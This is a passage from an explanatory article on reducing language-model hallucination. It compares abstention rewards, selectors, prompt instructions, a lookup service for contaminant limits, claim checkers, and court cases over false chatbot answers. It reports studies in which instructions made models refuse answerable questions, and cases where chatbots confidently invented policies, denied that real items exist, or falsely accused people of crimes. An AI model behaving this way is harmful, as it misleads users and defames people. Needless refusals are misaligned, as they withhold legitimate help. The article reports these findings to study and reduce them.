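TruthRL removed about four fifths of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by about 4 points. Its share of right answers was 10 points lower than that of the model trained only for accuracy. When the TruthRL model did answer, it was still wrong 41% of the time, so anyone who assumed that an answer was correct because the model gave one would often be misled. The trade-off was better when the model also received retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, while right ones fell only from 38.6% to 37.6%.

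The size of the reward matters a great deal. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and an abstention earned an adjustable amount r. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays better than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2.

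With r at 0.3, a model should answer only if it is more than 65% sure. After training, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. It lost about nine right answers for every ten errors removed, a much worse trade-off than in the invented example.

Granite-3.3-2B started at 46.8% accuracy, well below the 65% confidence that the same reward requires, and it abstained on every question. At r = −0.25, the required confidence drops to 37.5%, and Granite abstained on only 7% of questions. A model that cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones does best by treating all questions alike, which may explain why Granite abstained on all questions in one case and very few in the other. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

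Reinforcement learning also cannot reward a reply that the model never produces. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never output "I don't know" before training and never did afterwards. To address this, Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it then abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, and right answers fell from 50% to 35%.

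Other researchers adjust the reward question by question. For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for abstaining when the model's estimated chance of success is low. It also adjusts the reward when the model starts to fall into a single habit. For *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a small model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for explaining what was missing. They report that it handled such questions about as well as much larger systems and still did well on answerable ones. Abstaining with an explanation would suit the plutonium question, because a bare "I don't know" leaves out the useful part of the answer.

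### Training compared with answer selection

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate selector that withholds doubtful answers. In the October 2026 comparison by Terven and colleagues, the selector produced a reliable improvement on trivia questions, but reinforcement learning did not. The selector also took less time to train, with three runs taking 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

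Most of the selector's extra answers came at the stricter of the two thresholds, 0.85. There the simpler filter, which used the model's own judgement of its answers, let through 2 of 2,000 trivia answers, both right. The selector let through 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

The scoring rule may explain the poor results of reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so when all the sampled replies to a question are answers, raising the threshold τ lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The penalty can make the model more cautious only when at least one of the replies is an abstention. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this explains the differences between their runs, and they point out that Wei and colleagues used a different training set-up.

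Comparing two cautious systems fairly is harder than it looks, because the one that answers fewer questions usually makes fewer errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), therefore compares systems that answer the same share of questions. It splits the error rate among answers into parts:

error rate = r₀/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c.

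- r₀ is the error rate when the original model answers everything.
- c is the share of questions that the system answers.
- G is the number of answers that training corrected, minus the number that it spoiled, divided by the number of answers given.
- D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

In the invented example, r₀ is 0.2, c is 0.85, G is 0 because the answers themselves did not change, and D is 130/150, or 0.867. The formula gives

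0.2/0.85 − 0 − 0.867 × 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.082,

which matches the 8.2% in the table.

Zhang and colleagues applied this formula to TruthRL with three models and three sets of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined to answer, the original model would have got an average of 84.3% wrong. For a filter that used semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among repeated answers, the figure was 84.6%, and the filter needed no training. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall. Under the formula, this lead came from G, as the training had mostly made the model better at answering.

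They therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and added a filter afterwards. When the filter used a probe of the model's internal activity, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The combination beat TruthRL on only one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, and did slightly worse on average on the other two. All three had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to leading chatbots.

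The stronger argument for a separate filter is that a developer can raise its threshold for medical questions and lower it for pub quizzes without retraining anything. TruthRL offered little such control. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases.

### Instructions in the prompt

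Developers who build on another company's model usually can't retrain it or read its internal activity, but they can write its instructions. The simplest instruction is to say "I don't know" when unsure, and its effect varies greatly between models. When Zong and colleagues tested it with questions about little-known subjects, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of them and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

The researchers' own method, I-CALM, uses a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence and tells it the score for each outcome. In the main version, a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention +0.4. The prompt also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. To find out how many right answers the model had missed by abstaining, the researchers then made it guess at every question it had declined.

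With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. It held back 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. Simply holding back answers below a cut-off in the model's stated confidence worked slightly better for this model, as 32.3% were wrong when it gave the same number of answers. I-CALM did better than the cut-off on Llama 3 8B and marginally better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

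Models do not adjust precisely to the scores announced in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, a model maximizing its score would answer only when its confidence was above 70%. With a penalty of 100, the threshold would rise above 99%, so the model should almost stop answering. But in a version of the prompt without the principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed GPT-5 mini's error rate, which went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%. Developers therefore have to test each wording on the model they use, and test it again when the model changes.

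### A service for regulatory limits

All these methods leave some errors, because they rely on estimates of whether the model is right. A service that answers only questions about legal limits for contaminants can avoid most of the guessing. It could work as follows:

1. **Identify the substance, the jurisdiction and the kind of water.** A language model can extract these from an ordinary question. If the user doesn't name a country, the service asks. If the user writes only "plutonium", it covers both the alpha-emitting isotopes and plutonium-241.
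2. **Look up the limit in a maintained table of legal texts.** Each entry gives the value, the unit, the legal status, the section, the date of the text and the date when a person last checked it. Proposals and emergency levels carry their own status, so the service cannot present IEER's 0.15 picocuries per litre (pCi/L) as federal law.
3. **Allow results other than a number.** One of them should be "no separate limit, covered by this group limit".
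4. **Block any number that the source does not contain.** Before the user sees the reply, ordinary software compares every figure and section number in it with the entry. The invented limit of 3.2 pCi/L and the invented section 141.68 would both fail.
5. **Show the passage and its date.** The federal section on radionuclides doesn't mention plutonium, so the service should also show a source that makes the connection, such as the draft federal profile of plutonium.
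6. **Log every reply and correct errors.** The log records which entry the service used. If that entry turns out to be wrong, the operator can find everyone who received it and tell them.

The table below gives some of the results that the third step should allow.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Plutonium-239, US public water system | No separate limit. It counts towards the limit of 15 pCi/L on total alpha radiation. |
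| Plutonium-241, US public water system | No separate limit. It counts towards the dose limit of 4 millirem a year. |
| Plutonium in Colorado's rivers | 0.15 pCi/L, a state standard for surface water |
| Plutonium in a private well | The federal limits do not apply. |
| A substance that nobody has entered | The service has no information. A limit may exist. |

The last row needs its own wording because "there is no limit" and "I have found no limit" are different claims, which models often confuse. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with questions about items added to the computer game Minecraft after the cut-off date of the documents available to the models. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Gemma 4 31B replied that the documents did not give this information, while Qwen3 32B asserted that the game has no such item. Qwen3's reply resembles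 a careful correction of a false premise, but the game does have copper horse armour.

A model that answered the plutonium question the way Qwen does would be right by luck. The same approach would produce a false answer about a contaminant that EPA began regulating last month. The answer "no separate limit" is safe only if someone has checked a complete list, such as EPA's.

*DeclineCraft* also reports differences between models and between search methods that developers would miss if they compared only accuracy. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Next 80B scored about the same on answerable questions, 70% and 72%. When the documents lacked the answer, Gemma reported this 83% of the time and Qwen3-Next 12% of the time. Across eleven models, the average rate fell with more searching, from 57% after one search that returned five passages to 52% with ten passages and 45% when the models could request further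 searches.

The check on numbers can also give the wrong result. It would accept the false claim "Plutonium has its own limit of 15 pCi/L" because the source contains the number 15, and it would reject a correct conversion to 0.555 becquerels per litre because the source gives only picocuries. It is safer to have ordinary software convert the units and insert the table's values into fixed sentences, so that the language model interprets the question but never writes the limit.

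Such a service makes fewer errors, but each one affects every user who looks up that limit. If an employee types 51 instead of 15, asking again will return the same wrong number, so a second person should check each entry against the official text. The service also costs money to maintain and can't answer questions outside its table, which makes it a poor model for a general chatbot.

### Checking each claim automatically

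Where no table exists, a builder can have software check the chatbot's draft against its sources. A typical checker splits the draft into single claims, searches the sources for a passage relevant to each, and asks a language model whether the passage supports the claim. The product then removes or marks the unsupported claims. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, uses this approach to measure the share of facts in a long text that a chosen source supports.

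Each stage can introduce errors. Suppose the draft says that alpha-emitting plutonium counts towards the 15 pCi/L limit. If the first step shortens this to "plutonium counts towards the limit", the claim becomes false for plutonium-241. The search may miss the passage that supports a claim, or the judging model may misread the passage.

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when most claims are supported. Suppose it catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

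| | 100 unsupported claims | 10 unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 90 | 9 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 45 | about 50 |
| False alarms, as a share of all flags | 33% | about 85% |
| Unsupported claims that users still see | 10 | 1 |

As the chatbot improves, a growing share of the warnings are mistakes, and users may learn to ignore them.

Automatic checkers vary widely in accuracy. In *DeclineCraft*, the model that sorted replies into abstentions, denials and answers agreed with the human majority on 96% of a sample of 70. Most disagreements were over replies that admitted ignorance but then denied the premise. Terven and colleagues used a program that compared the wording of each answer with a list of accepted answers. When they reviewed 150 replies by hand, they found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong. They chose the sample by category,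 based on the program's marks and the filters' decisions, so 40 in 150 is not the program's overall error rate. They had also tried a language model as a judge, but dropped it after it gave the expected verdict in only 44 of 56 test cases.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined two safeguards. The first is an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The second is a gate outside the model, which calculates a score from three measurements between 0 and 1:

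S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3.

A is the share of three repeated answers that agree. P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a reworded one. C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The system blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten for each of five situations. In one, the supplied text contained the answer. In the other four, the text lacked the answer, the sources contradicted each other, the text was related but insufficient, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The table gives the share of questions on which each model gave an answer it should not have.

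| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate failed most often when sources disagreed. The two GPT-4o models tended to pick one source and repeat its claim consistently, and the gate let through seven of their ten answers. An answer can pass the gate with measurements as low as A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, which give S = 0.54, just under the threshold. For plutonium, one page that gives Colorado's 0.15 and another that gives the federal 15 could produce this kind of consistent answer.

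The instruction also made both GPT-4o models refuse one of the ten questions that they could have answered. The gate refused none of these ten, but adding it to the instruction helped only GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the three models. Even there, the difference between 6% and 4% is a single question.

In a second test, with 100 questions and no supplied text, GPT-3.5-turbo ignored the instruction 38 times and the gate blocked all of its answers. The test favored the gate, because C is always 0 without a text, which makes an answer much more likely to be blocked, and every answer counted as an error even if it was true. The full system also needs about 22 calls to the model for each question. Hintsanen presents it as a research design, and three older models from one company are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere.

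### Responsibility for wrong answers

Developers also rely on warnings. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* tells people to use ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source" and to verify quotations, data and references. It warns that the model can express high confidence in an incorrect answer. This leaves the checking to users, but those in the conversations Biswas and Lin studied questioned or disputed fewer than three in ten of the answers.

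A company can't always shift responsibility this way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for a false answer from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but its reply linked to a page that said the airline gave no such refunds after travel.

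Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the linked page, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website less than another. The airline did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show whether a language model invented the policy.

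Data-protection law can also be used against invented claims about people. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons. The reply also included true details, including his home town and the number of his children. The complaint relies on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb argues that a disclaimer does not remove that duty. The law would not cover an invented limit for plutonium in drinking water, because that isn't information about a person.

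A court in the US state of Georgia gave more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, noting that ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and that he had soon established that the claim was false. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any harm. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg was stricter, issuing an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact.

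These decisions come from different countries and areas of law, so they do not establish a general rule. The facts also differed, since Moffatt relied on a company's statement about its own fares and lost money, whereas the journalist in Georgia did not believe what he read. A service that advertised itself as a source of legal limits would be in a position closer to Air Canada's, because its users would have good reason to act on its numbers.
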